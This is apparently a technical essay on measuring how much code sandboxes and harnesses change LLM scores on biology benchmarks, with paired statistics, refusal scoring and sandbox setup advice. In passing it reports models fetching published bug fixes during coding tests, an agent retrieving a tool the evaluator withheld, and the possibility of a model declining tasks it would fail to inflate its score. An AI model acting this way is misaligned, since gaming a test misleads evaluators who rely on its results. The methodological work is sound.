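Tool access substantially raised scores on SeqQA2 and CloningQA and narrowed the differences between models. Laurent and colleagues call tools a "great equalizer" on these tasks. That makes sense if the models solved them with code, because Python counts letters equally well for every model. Across the whole benchmark, however, the range of the five models' average scores widened from 8 percentage points without tools to 14 with them.

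The models had search and code together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one helped. Laurent and colleagues say it was "likely" code, and Laurent's earlier announcement, *LABBench2* (2026), says "presumably". This seems right for SeqQA2. A biologist at Edison Scientific wrote a template for each of 20 kinds of question, and the team filled each template with 20 different sets of sequences or data, so the answers are probably not online. Code's role is less clear for CloningQA, because a model could use search to find where an enzyme cuts or how a standard assembly method works.

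The subtasks that gained most from tools involve calculation. One is GC content, the share of a DNA sequence made up of G and C, which takes a single line:

```
(seq.count("G") + seq.count("C")) / len(seq)
```

Another example is enzyme kinetics, the study of how fast enzyme-driven reactions run under different conditions. A model may give the right equation and still get the arithmetic wrong.

Every model did worst on tasks that required finding or changing a particular part of a longer sequence, such as designing primers or identifying an amino acid. They all did better on tasks about whole sequences, such as judging how repetitive a sequence is or scoring how well two sequences line up.

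Primer design shows why a sandbox isn't enough for the harder group. The model has to locate the target, write one primer as the reverse complement of the DNA (the opposite strand, read backwards) and keep the two melting temperatures close. Python can carry out each step exactly, but the model has to include them all, and a program that omits the reverse complement still runs without an error. An overall SeqQA2 score averages these problems with GC content questions, so two models with the same score may have different weaknesses.

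### How the sequence reaches the model

Many SeqQA2 and CloningQA tasks come in three versions: one includes the sequence in the prompt, one provides it in an attached file, and one requires the model to retrieve it from a source of its choice.

Models generally scored a little higher when the sequence was in the prompt than when it was in a file. On SeqQA2, scores were nearly as high with files for the models that accept them. GPT-5.2 Pro's file scores were artificially low because its interface did not accept the file types. On CloningQA, however, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools appeared to do better with files than with the sequence in the prompt.

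Laurent and colleagues suggest that length is the reason, since the cloning sequences are often 3,000 bases or longer. A program can read a sequence directly from a file, so the model doesn't risk copying errors by typing it into its code. This explanation fits the difference well, but with 14 tasks the difference itself could be due to chance.

Models performed very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence themselves, even with tools. A correct program for finding cut sites gives a wrong answer if it runs on the wrong plasmid. The low retrieval scores therefore don't show that these models can't analyze DNA with Python, because many of them may never have found the right sequence. To measure what code execution adds, evaluators need the versions that supply the sequence.

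### Why newer LABBench2 scores look so much higher

By September 2026, much higher LABBench2 scores had been published. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, Zeeb (2026) reports 86.2% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.2% for Claude Opus 5, attributing the figures to the table in Google's launch announcement. Zeeb writes for Vellum, which sells an AI assistant.

The Gemini figure needs a better source. The text of Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, gives results for finance, law and cybersecurity but none for LABBench2. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page for the evaluation methods. Zeeb also gives exactly 86.2% for two unrelated results: the same model's score on a chart-reading benchmark and a sister model's score on finding software vulnerabilities. The repeated number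 may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

The figure, if right, is 25 percentage points above GPT-5.2's with-tools average, and no model from the original comparison comes close. Even averaging the best score on each of the 15 sub-benchmarks gives only 67%. Newer models are surely better, and scores on some other benchmarks rose even faster during 2026, but several other things may have changed as well.

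Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page says the benchmark can be run with the model alone, with tools on the AI company's servers, or with an agent working in a sandbox. The evaluator also chooses which families to include and how to deliver the files. A run that left out SuppQA2 and DbQA2, or that supplied every sequence as a file, would produce a higher score than the full set with retrieval. Zeeb does not give the tools, families or delivery method used for the 86.2% score. If Google gave its model a full terminal and many turns, some of the improvement comes from the harness. Google says that Gemini 3.8 Flash takes extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly on complex tasks, so a generous turn limit could affect the score.

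The number of tasks also grew slightly, from 1,892 in the February 2026 announcement to 1,912 in the May paper, but that is too small a change to explain much. The larger problem is that neither new score comes with a no-tool score for the same model, so neither shows how much tools contributed.

### A tool made for the task

A model with general-purpose tools may still lack a reliable way to do a particular job. In *Paving the way for agents in biology*, an essay published by Anthropic, Luebbert (2026) describes a test of this using NCBI Virus, a large American collection of virus sequence records. Researchers use it to track outbreaks and to check whether diagnostic tests still work. Much of its filtering is available only through menus on the website, and doing the same filtering from a program can take several hundred lines of code and several different interfaces.

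Luebbert's team wrote 120 realistic requests covering 40 pathogens and checked the correct number of records for each by hand. They gave the requests to six AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the biology agent Biomni, and repeated each one three times. The systems' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%.

The same system could also give very different answers to the same request. A request for Ebola virus sequences from the first half of 2014 should have returned 266 records. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 with web search and code execution returned 106 on its first attempt, 15 on its second and 5 on its third.

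Errors of that size affected later analysis. From the correct records, the researchers estimated that the viruses in the outbreak had a common ancestor in January 2014. One of the incomplete sets gave 1922, and the set of 106 gave April 2014. The second error is harder to spot because it is only a few months.

The agents sometimes stopped partway through very large sets of results, applied filters wrongly, or misread fields whose meaning depends on convention. They had the most trouble with requests that combined more than three or four filters.

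The team then built gget virus, a program that reproduces the website's filters. It uses the databases' own filters where possible and applies the rest itself afterwards. It fetches large results in batches so that nothing gets cut off, and it logs the steps that led to the final set. The same request on the same data always produces the same result. With gget virus, every system scored above 90%, the best reached 99.7%, and most of the variation between attempts disappeared.

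The systems' scores differed by as much as 74 percentage points without gget virus and by less than 10 with it. This comparison was between two sets of tools, because at least one system could already search the web and run code without gget virus.

The same team made the tool and wrote the test, so a tool that reproduces a website's filters was tested on questions about those filters, where it should do unusually well. Anthropic and OpenAI provided the computing credits, according to HPI, the German institute whose researcher Ferdous Nasri coordinated the project, but nothing in the design obviously favours either company. The result is convincing for NCBI Virus, but it is unclear whether purpose-built tools would help as much with the 43 data sources in DbQA2.

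Luebbert herself expects the advantage to shrink as models get better at navigating awkward databases, and the test showed a small sign of this. An agent with internet access can sometimes fetch a tool the evaluator left out. In one of the 360 runs where GPT-5.5 was not given gget virus, it found the tool by itself and used it. None of its other attempts at that request gave the right answer.

An older comparison also found that scores depend on more than whether a model has tools. It used a subset of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 6% alone and 12.2% with access to research, while Biomni scored 17.3%. Claude's gain came from looking things up, so it doesn't measure the effect of Python. Biomni's further lead may be partly due to its instructions as well as its tools.

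### A case outside biology where tools hardly helped

LVBench tests understanding of long videos. Zeeb lists Gemini 3.8 Flash's score as 87.8% in "agentic" mode, where a model would normally call tools, and 87.1% in "static" mode. Zeeb doesn't list the agentic mode's tools, so they may have included web search, but search would be little help with a question about what happens in a particular video.

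The difference is 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The model had the video in both modes, and most such questions don't need a long calculation. It also had at most 12.9 points left to gain. The agentic mode gained about a twentieth of those points, whereas on LABBench2, tools and extra effort together gained GPT-5.2 about two-fifths of the points it had left.

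## How to isolate the effect of tools

Nobody can tell how much of the LABBench2 gains came from Python. Most published scores have the same problem, because a model's runs with and without tools usually differ in other ways too.

Runs with and without tools can differ in more than tool access. The with-tools prompt is longer and often tells the model to plan or check its work. The model may answer with a multiple-choice letter in one run and a file in the other. A model that calls tools takes many turns, which gives it more tokens to think with and more chances to correct itself. One team may report the average score over several attempts, while another reports the share of questions the model got right at least once.

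The scoring rule and the harness can each change a score about as much as tool access does. *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy et al., 2026) gave models 100 decisions from early drug research, with three attempts at each. In one harness, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 59.3% of its attempts, but it passed 72 of the 100 tasks at least once. Reporting the higher figure adds almost 13 percentage points without any change to the model or its tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites a software-repair benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

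### Running the same questions twice

The best way to measure what a sandbox adds is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it, and to keep everything else the same, including the wording of the questions, the reasoning effort, the answer format, the grader and the number of attempts. Any token limit should cover everything the model writes, including its code, or the model with tools gets more tokens to reason with.

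Some differences between the two conditions are unavoidable, because the with-tools prompt has to describe the tools and a model that runs code gets extra turns to respond to the output. Evaluators can check whether the extra turns matter by letting the no-tool model revise its answer, as Koplow and colleagues did with their puzzle. They can also add a condition in which the model writes a program but can't run it, as Tong and colleagues did.

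Separating the effect of Python from that of web search requires testing four conditions: no tools, code only, search only, and both. Suppose code alone adds 10 percentage points (pp), search alone adds 10 pp, and the two together add 12 pp. Search then also solves most of the questions that code solves. Code adds 10 pp for a model with no other tools but only 2 pp for one that can already search, so evaluators have to report which of these gains they measured.

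A model with access to a sandbox may not use it, so comparing scores with and without tools measures the effect of offering code execution rather than the effect of using it. The model's score on the questions where it ran code isn't comparable with its score on the rest, because the model chose when to run code, probably on questions that looked hard or involved a lot of calculation.

Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

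| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with tools** | 90 | 50 |
| **Wrong with tools** | 14 | 46 |

The model got 104 questions right without tools, or 52%, and 140 with them, or 70%. Call the number of questions n, the number right only with tools b, and the number right only without them c. Then

```
effect         = (b − c) / n
standard error = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n
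```

The standard error comes from scoring each question +1 if only the with-tools answer is right, −1 if only the no-tool answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score, (b − c)/n, is the effect. The squared scores average (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this question-by-question analysis whenever two sets of answers cover the same questions. Its formula uses n − 1 in one place instead of n, which makes little difference with 200 questions.

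In the example, b is 50 and c is 14:

```
effect         = (50 − 14) / 200             = 0.18
standard error = sqrt(64 − 36²/200) / 200    ≈ 0.038
95% interval   = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.038         ≈ 0.11 to 0.25
```

The sandbox therefore adds 18 pp, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 25 pp.

With only the two percentages, a reader would have to treat the runs as separate samples. The standard error would then be 0.048 and the interval about 9 to 27 percentage points. An unpaired analysis would need about 320 questions in each run, instead of 200, to match the precision of the paired one. Pairing helps because mostly the same questions are easy or hard in both runs, and the analysis removes that shared variation.

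McNemar's exact test uses the same counts. If tools made no difference, each of the 64 questions on which the runs disagreed would be equally likely to favour either run, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 14 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Neither the test nor the interval can reveal a flaw in the design. For example, if the with-tools prompt also told the model to check its work, the 18 pp difference would include any effect of that instruction.

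### Questions solved in at least one run

The model in the example answered 154 of the 200 questions (77%) correctly in at least one of the two runs. This figure is useful in a capability evaluation because the with-tools score of 70% leaves out 14 questions that the model answered correctly only without tools.

But 77% overstates what the model can do, because a second run adds some correct answers even when nothing has changed. Le and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 passed 41 tasks on all three attempts, 24 on exactly two and 7 on exactly one. If we pick two of the three attempts at random, the model passes about 70% of tasks at least once, compared with 59.3% for a single attempt, so running it twice in the same set-up adds about 10 percentage points.

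Any two of those attempts also disagreed on about 21% of the tasks. If the model in the invented example were that inconsistent, two identical runs would disagree on about 41 of the 200 questions, or about 20 in each direction. All 14 questions it lost with tools could then be due to chance, so they would not be evidence that the sandbox hurt its performance. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because a model that guesses twice at a question with four options will be right at least once 44% of the time.

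A user also doesn't have the answer key, so when the two runs disagree, they have to decide which answer to trust. A user who picked at random would get the 90 questions that both runs answered correctly, plus on average half of the 64 that only one did. That comes to 61%, which is worse than always using the sandbox. Reaching 77% would require a reliable way to check the answers, which exists for some problems, such as cloning plans that can be simulated, but not for many others.

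An evaluator can run each condition twice to check whether the model solves different questions with tools than without them. If one with-tools run and one no-tool run together solve clearly more questions than two with-tools runs, the no-tool run adds more solved questions than repetition alone would.

### How many questions it takes

Small tests can detect only very large effects. Laurent and colleagues' CloningQA has 14 tasks. For McNemar's exact test to reach the usual 5% threshold, a model would have to solve at least six tasks with tools that it failed without them, and fail none that it had solved without them. If it failed one such task, it would have to gain at least eight.

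Liu and Han (2026) calculated the same kind of limit for coding tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, after rerunning models with nothing changed. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. With that much random variation, a 45-task test detects a true difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time. A 445-task test detects a difference of about 5 percentage points four times in five.

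Asking each question more than once reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a limit. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes to the variance. The evaluator averages the scores for each question with and without tools, then analyses the differences between those averages. Treating every answer as a separate question would make the result look more precise than it is.

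A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against lowering it just to make scores steadier, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can shift the scores.

Related questions also make results look more precise than they are. For example, SeqQA2's 400 tasks come from 20 templates. A model that can write a working primer program for one version of a template can probably reuse the idea for the other 19, so the test may provide little more information than 20 independent questions would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlated scores within a group of questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

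A comparison also needs a rule for unfinished runs. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, started one comparison with 187 tasks and kept only the 169 that had complete results in both conditions within eight minutes. In a test of tools, this rule could hide failures that a user would notice, because it could remove the tasks on which running code takes too long. Counting a time-out as a wrong answer keeps those tasks in the comparison.

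### The same biology with and without required code

The DISSECT benchmark applies the paired approach to tasks that require code. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduces it as a set of nine biosecurity tasks. Some of the tasks form matched pairs that cover the same science, but only one task in each pair requires the model to write and run code. The researchers tested several leading models on two of these pairs, covering molecular biology and reasoning about biosecurity.

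Some models that scored near the maximum without code fell to near the minimum when the task required it. The ranking of the models could also change. A model that scores poorly on a biology test that requires code may therefore know the biology but fail at the programming. An evaluator who runs only that version can't tell whether the model lacks biology knowledge or programming skill. A developer would respond to these failures differently, since better training might fix one and better tools the other.

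The tool interface also triggered refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed the tools. Multiple-choice tests normally count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a filter that reacts to tools can make a model look less capable than it is. On tasks that depended mainly on reasoning, code tools could lower the score.

This evidence comes from only two pairs of tasks, and the researchers call it preliminary. Testing more models on the same pairs can show whether they have the same trouble with those tasks, but not whether biology tasks in general behave this way, since two pairs could show the same pattern by chance. The experiment establishes that the collapse can happen, which is reason enough to build the matched version of a task before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

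The large drops in DISSECT are compatible with the large gains in LABBench2, where code was optional. A model that must use Python will fail a task if its program fails, even if it understands the biology well.

### The same model in a different harness

Adding a sandbox often means switching to another harness, so evaluators need to know how much the harness alone affects scores. The evidence on this looks contradictory at first.

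Liu and Han ran seven models through three coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode have long instructions and separate tools for searching and editing files. Mini-SWE-agent has short instructions and only a command line. No harness did consistently better across the models. Over four models and more than 400 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning one harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Once a model had a working command line, the extra tools made little difference on average.

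One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, on which OpenCode scored 8 to 9 pp below the other two harnesses. The most likely reason is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its runs ended there, 33 of them in failure. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on which OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 pp on the hard tasks. Comparing harnesses on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how they will compare on another.

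Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, with two runs each. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks.

That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so the differences between models were bound to be small. Their weakest harness could not retry a failed tool call or shorten a long conversation, so the differences between harnesses were likely to be large. Liu and Han compared finished products that people use. Both results make sense if the harness matters mainly when it lacks something the model needs.

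On scientific tasks, the effect of the harness also varies by model. In *ASI-Bench* (2026), the model MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 16.17 in its developer's harness and 23.25 in Claude Code, but changing the harness made little difference to Kimi K3's score.

The most extreme case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

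The two harnesses treat the model's memory differently. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Even these two headline scores don't match in every other respect, because Astra got 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

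| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, the difference ranges from 36 to about 80 percentage points. Effort has a large effect in the standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who tested effort in only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

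OpenAI had already reported a similar effect on an older model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed old messages. The standard harness had discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

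None of this gain came from a Python sandbox. ARC Prize tested Astra with a sandbox in a third harness, where Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. An evaluator who compared the standard harness with one that had both a sandbox and a better memory might have attributed the whole gain to the sandbox.

News reports also mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had printed, was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement between the models was 55 percentage points, not 92.

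### Prompts or tools?

Harnesses differ in their instructions as well as their tools, and researchers have begun to separate the two in biology benchmarks. Le and colleagues ran five models in two harnesses each, keeping the task text and submission method the same. Pi, a minimal open-source harness, beat Claude Code by 4.4 percentage points on the Claude models (95% interval 1.2 to 7.8) and OpenAI's Codex by 5.5 points on the GPT models (1.2 to 9.8). These differences are about as large as the gain from one version of Claude Opus to the next. Part of the difference between Pi and Codex comes from tools, because Codex never displayed the figures that some tasks depended on.

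LatchBio, the company behind TxBench-PP, tries to explain the difference between Pi and Claude Code in a blog post, *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks*. In its comparison using Opus 4.8, Pi was 4.6 percentage points ahead on TxBench-PP, where the tasks are short, but Claude Code was 4.8 points ahead on ScBench-Long, which consists of longer analyses of single-cell data.

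Claude Code's instructions tell the model to plan, keep a to-do list and verify its work, while Pi's contain very little guidance. LatchBio kept Pi's tools, the model, the tasks and the grader the same, and tested three versions of added instructions modelled on Claude Code's. One told the model to claim only what the data robustly supported, another told it to keep a to-do list and verify its result before finishing, and the third combined the two. Pi behaved most like Claude Code with the to-do list version. The instruction to limit claims lowered scores on both benchmarks.

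One TxBench-PP task shows that more analysis can lead to a worse answer. The model had to decide which of three drug candidates should advance, and the correct answer was none. In Pi, it looked at the image and gave that answer within about 12 steps. In Claude Code, it wrote several analysis scripts, took almost 30 steps, and recommended a candidate on all three attempts.

LatchBio concludes that instructions, not tools, explain the differences between the harnesses. Its experiment supports the claim about instructions, since it shows that a few sentences of prompt can change a score by several points. It does not rule out an effect from tools, because it never varied them.

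The scBench-Long difference is also very small. LatchBio ran each of the benchmark's 21 tasks three times, giving 63 runs per model and harness. *scBench-Long* (2026) reports 16 successful runs for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 13 in Pi, so the 4.8 pp difference comes from three runs. With GPT-5.5, its two harnesses tied at 10 successful runs, and with GPT-5.4, Pi did better than Codex. The reversal between short and long tasks may be real, but a difference of three runs is far too small to establish it.

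In the same experiment, extra attempts inflated the combined total for four prompts. LatchBio counted the tasks that Opus 4.8 solved at least once under any of the prompts, including Pi's original one. This total was 8.0 pp higher than the best single prompt's on TxBench-PP and 14.3 pp higher on ScBench-Long, which LatchBio takes to mean that the model solves different tasks under different prompts. But the combined total came from twelve attempts per task, and the single-prompt total came from three. Twelve attempts with one prompt would also have solved more tasks than three did, and without that result we can't tell how much the variety of prompts added.

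### When a harness changes the refusals

A harness can also affect whether a model answers at all. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts et al., 2026) tested 16 model-harness combinations on 100 pathogen surveillance tasks, such as identifying a virus lineage or detecting signs of genetic engineering. Each combination attempted each task three times, for about 4,800 runs. The models received raw or nearly raw sequencing data and had to choose their own methods.

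The researchers removed names and other clues from the files because a model could often identify the organism from a leftover filename, without any analysis. A comparison of scores with and without tools would need the same precaution, since such clues could let a model answer without using the sandbox.

The combinations of model and harness passed about 14% to 50% of gradable attempts. Opus 4.8 in Pi and GPT-5.5 in Codex tied for first at 50.2%. The models nearly always chose suitable programs, and most of their mistakes came from using the wrong reference data, threshold or filter. Spotting an unexpected organism was the hardest kind of task, with a 20% pass rate.

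All the runs used identical sandboxes with the same bioinformatics programs, but OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% of tasks in the Pi harness and only 8% to 9% of the same tasks in Codex. Wintermute et al. (2026) measured refusals on a separate set of biology tasks and found that most came from the AI company's filter, before the model had begun to reason. Such a filter may receive the harness's instructions along with the task, which could explain why the same request gets through in one harness and not in another.

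Bhasin and colleagues leave refusals out of the pass rate. LatchBio defends this choice for a companion benchmark, arguing that a model can demonstrate ability only on questions it attempts and that counting refusals as failures would penalise the model for its safeguards. This is reasonable for a capability evaluation, but it means that the pass rates of different combinations cover different tasks. Opus 4.8's 50.2% in Pi, for example, covers only 83 of the 100 tasks. A model could also raise its score by declining tasks it was likely to fail, although Bhasin and colleagues saw no sign of that.

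How refusals are scored can easily change a comparison. Suppose a model refuses 28% of tasks in one harness and 8% in another, and passes half of the rest in both. Excluding refusals gives a score of 50% in both harnesses. Counting them as wrong gives 36% and 46%, a difference of 10 pp that comes from refusals rather than ability in biology or programming.

The fairest way to compare scores with and without tools is to calculate the effect on questions the model attempted in both conditions, and to report the refusals in each condition alongside it. Counting every refusal as wrong gives a second estimate, which is closer to what a user would experience. If the two estimates differ much, the sandbox is changing which questions the model agrees to answer as well as which ones it can answer.

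### What a report needs to state

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score should come with a "harness card" that describes the software around the model, from its tools and time limits to how it handles errors. For a comparison with and without tools, readers need at least the following details for both conditions:

| Setting | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort and temperature | Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with effort |
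| Questions | Which ones, how many, how they group, and how the model receives the data | Related questions make a result look too precise |
| Prompt | Full text, including the harness's own instructions | LatchBio changed scores with a few added sentences |
| Tools | Each tool, package and version, and whether the task requires them | Required code can lower a score that optional code would raise |
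| Network | What the sandbox and any search tool can reach | See below |
| Limits | Tokens, turns, time and memory, and what happens when a run reaches a limit | OpenCode lost runs when responses hit a length limit |
| Memory | What the model keeps from one turn to the next | Astra gained at least 36 pp at equal effort |
| Attempts | How many, and whether the score is an average or a best result | Opus 4.8 scored 59.3% on average and 72% at best of three |
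| Refusals and faults | How many in each condition, and how the grader counted them | OpenAI's models refused about three times as often in Pi |
| Grading | Accepted formats and tolerances | A right answer in the wrong format may fail |

Network access belongs on the list because it can turn a test of problem-solving into a test of searching. Models had web access in Liu and Han's early runs, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model fetched the published fix for the software bug it was supposed to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network.

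Bhasin and colleagues describe their sandbox in a few sentences, which is enough for another team to build something similar. It had six processor cores, 34 GiB of memory, 512 GiB of disk space, a six-hour time limit and internet access. Evaluators need to count sandbox faults separately from the model's mistakes.

Evaluators should also report how many questions the model ran code on. If it used the sandbox on 10 of 200 questions, the effect may be small because the model rarely tried the tool, and a better prompt might get it to do so more often.

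If the questions are independent, readers can recalculate the effect and its interval from the four counts in the paired table. If the questions come in groups, readers need the result for each question. Repeating each condition unchanged takes more work, but it shows how many of the 50 gains and 14 losses in a table like the one above would have appeared without a change in tool access.

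## Building and checking the sandbox

When a model is tested with and without tools, a sandbox fault such as a missing Biopython install or too little memory lowers only the with-tools score, so the result looks like evidence that tools don't help. Repeating both conditions won't reveal the fault, because it affects every with-tools run equally. Evaluators have to look for it in the sandbox and the transcripts, preferably before they run any model whose score they plan to publish.

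### Packages, versions and data

Evaluators can choose what goes into a sandbox by having a biologist solve every task in it and note which programs and data they needed. They also need to install the common alternatives, because a sandbox with only the biologist's tools would favour models that happen to pick the same method. Plain Python is enough for the EcoRI question, for example, but a model may well try Biopython first. If Biopython is missing, a strong model can write the search itself, but a weaker one may use up its turns trying to install the package, and the evaluator may conclude that the model doesn't understand restriction enzymes.

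Evaluators must also choose between a live database and a local copy. A live database changes whenever researchers submit new records, so an answer key that was right in March may be wrong by June. A local copy with a fixed date avoids this, provided the evaluator works out the answer key from the same copy.

Evaluators also need to pin versions, which means recording the exact version of every package and installing it each time. Biopython, for example, replaced a function that returned GC content as a percentage with one that returns a fraction. A model that learned the old function gets an error in a new installation, while one that uses the new function may submit 0.42 when the reference answer is 42.

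In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Biomni ran in its own Python environment, separate from the other two harnesses. The researchers pinned every analysis library in it to the version the others used, so that package differences couldn't cause differences in results. The questions and the grading code need pinning too. The Inspect Evals entry for the benchmark by Laurent and colleagues names the exact revision of both, so another team can run the same test.

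### Memory and time limits

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how much a sandbox's resources matter, using coding tasks. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with recommended memory and processing power for each, and got scores that didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

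The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced the limits. For each task, such a system sets the amount of memory it guarantees and the amount at which it kills the run. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let runs exceed the figure briefly.

Anthropic then tried six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of them show the pattern:

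| Resources | Infrastructure error rate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 pp |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that rise, so the model must also have solved tasks by methods the limits had ruled out.

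One task is to modify a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some language models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the installation runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. A strict limit therefore also tests how economically a model uses memory, which a capability evaluation should do only on purpose.

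Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which it is killed. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent needless crashes, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method for version 4.0, running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, but the maintainers also fixed some tasks and removed others, so the new limits may not account for the whole improvement.

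The effect is smaller when tasks need little memory. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, the score rose by only 1.54 percentage points when Anthropic gave runs five times the baseline memory. That test covered 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction across several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect probably varies widely among biology tasks, since counting cut sites takes almost no memory and assembling a genome from raw sequencing data can take a lot.

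Time limits can distort scores too. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because a model responds more slowly when many people are using it, although it didn't measure the effect. If the clock keeps running while the evaluator waits for the model's provider, the model has less time to work when the provider is busy. Evaluators can stop the clock during those waits, or spread the runs over several days.

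### Internet access and instructions

Whether to allow internet access depends on what the task is meant to test. A question about the current contents of an online database needs a connection, while one that supplies its own sequence doesn't and is safer without it. Evaluators can also allow partial access, for example only to a package library and a few named databases, so that the model can install what it needs but can't search for the question.

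The instructions to the model also need to describe the sandbox: the main packages and their versions, the time and memory limits, where to save the answer, whether there is network access, and whether variables persist between calls. Without this information, a model in an offline sandbox may waste several turns trying to download a package that is already installed.

Too much detail in the instructions can give the answer away. A user would normally know that Biopython is available, so it is fair to tell the model. But telling it to switch Biopython's search to circular DNA would solve the only hard part of the plasmid question. Every model should get the same instructions.

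### Connecting each model to the tools

A working sandbox doesn't help a model whose interface can't accept the test files. GPT-5.2 Pro's interface, for example, didn't accept the file types that Laurent and colleagues used, so its scores with files don't measure how well it analyses a sequence file. A results table would be clearer if it marked those scores "not tested".

Biomni needed a fix before it could run with current Claude models. Each message in a chat model's context is labelled with its author. Biomni labelled code output as the model's own message, which current Claude models reject. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* relabelled the output as coming from the user and left its content unchanged. Without this fix, someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that Biomni couldn't do single-cell biology.

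A test lasting a few minutes would catch both faults. Before the pilot, each model opens one file of every type, runs a one-line program and reports the results, which the evaluator checks against known answers. If a model can't repeat the first ten letters of a file, it almost certainly didn't receive the file.

### Reference solutions

Each task then needs a reference solution, which the evaluator runs in the same sandbox and under the same limits as the models, and submits to the same grader. If the reference solution fails, a model's failure on that task is very little evidence about its ability. This step catches missing packages, memory limits that are too low and graders that read the answer from the wrong place.

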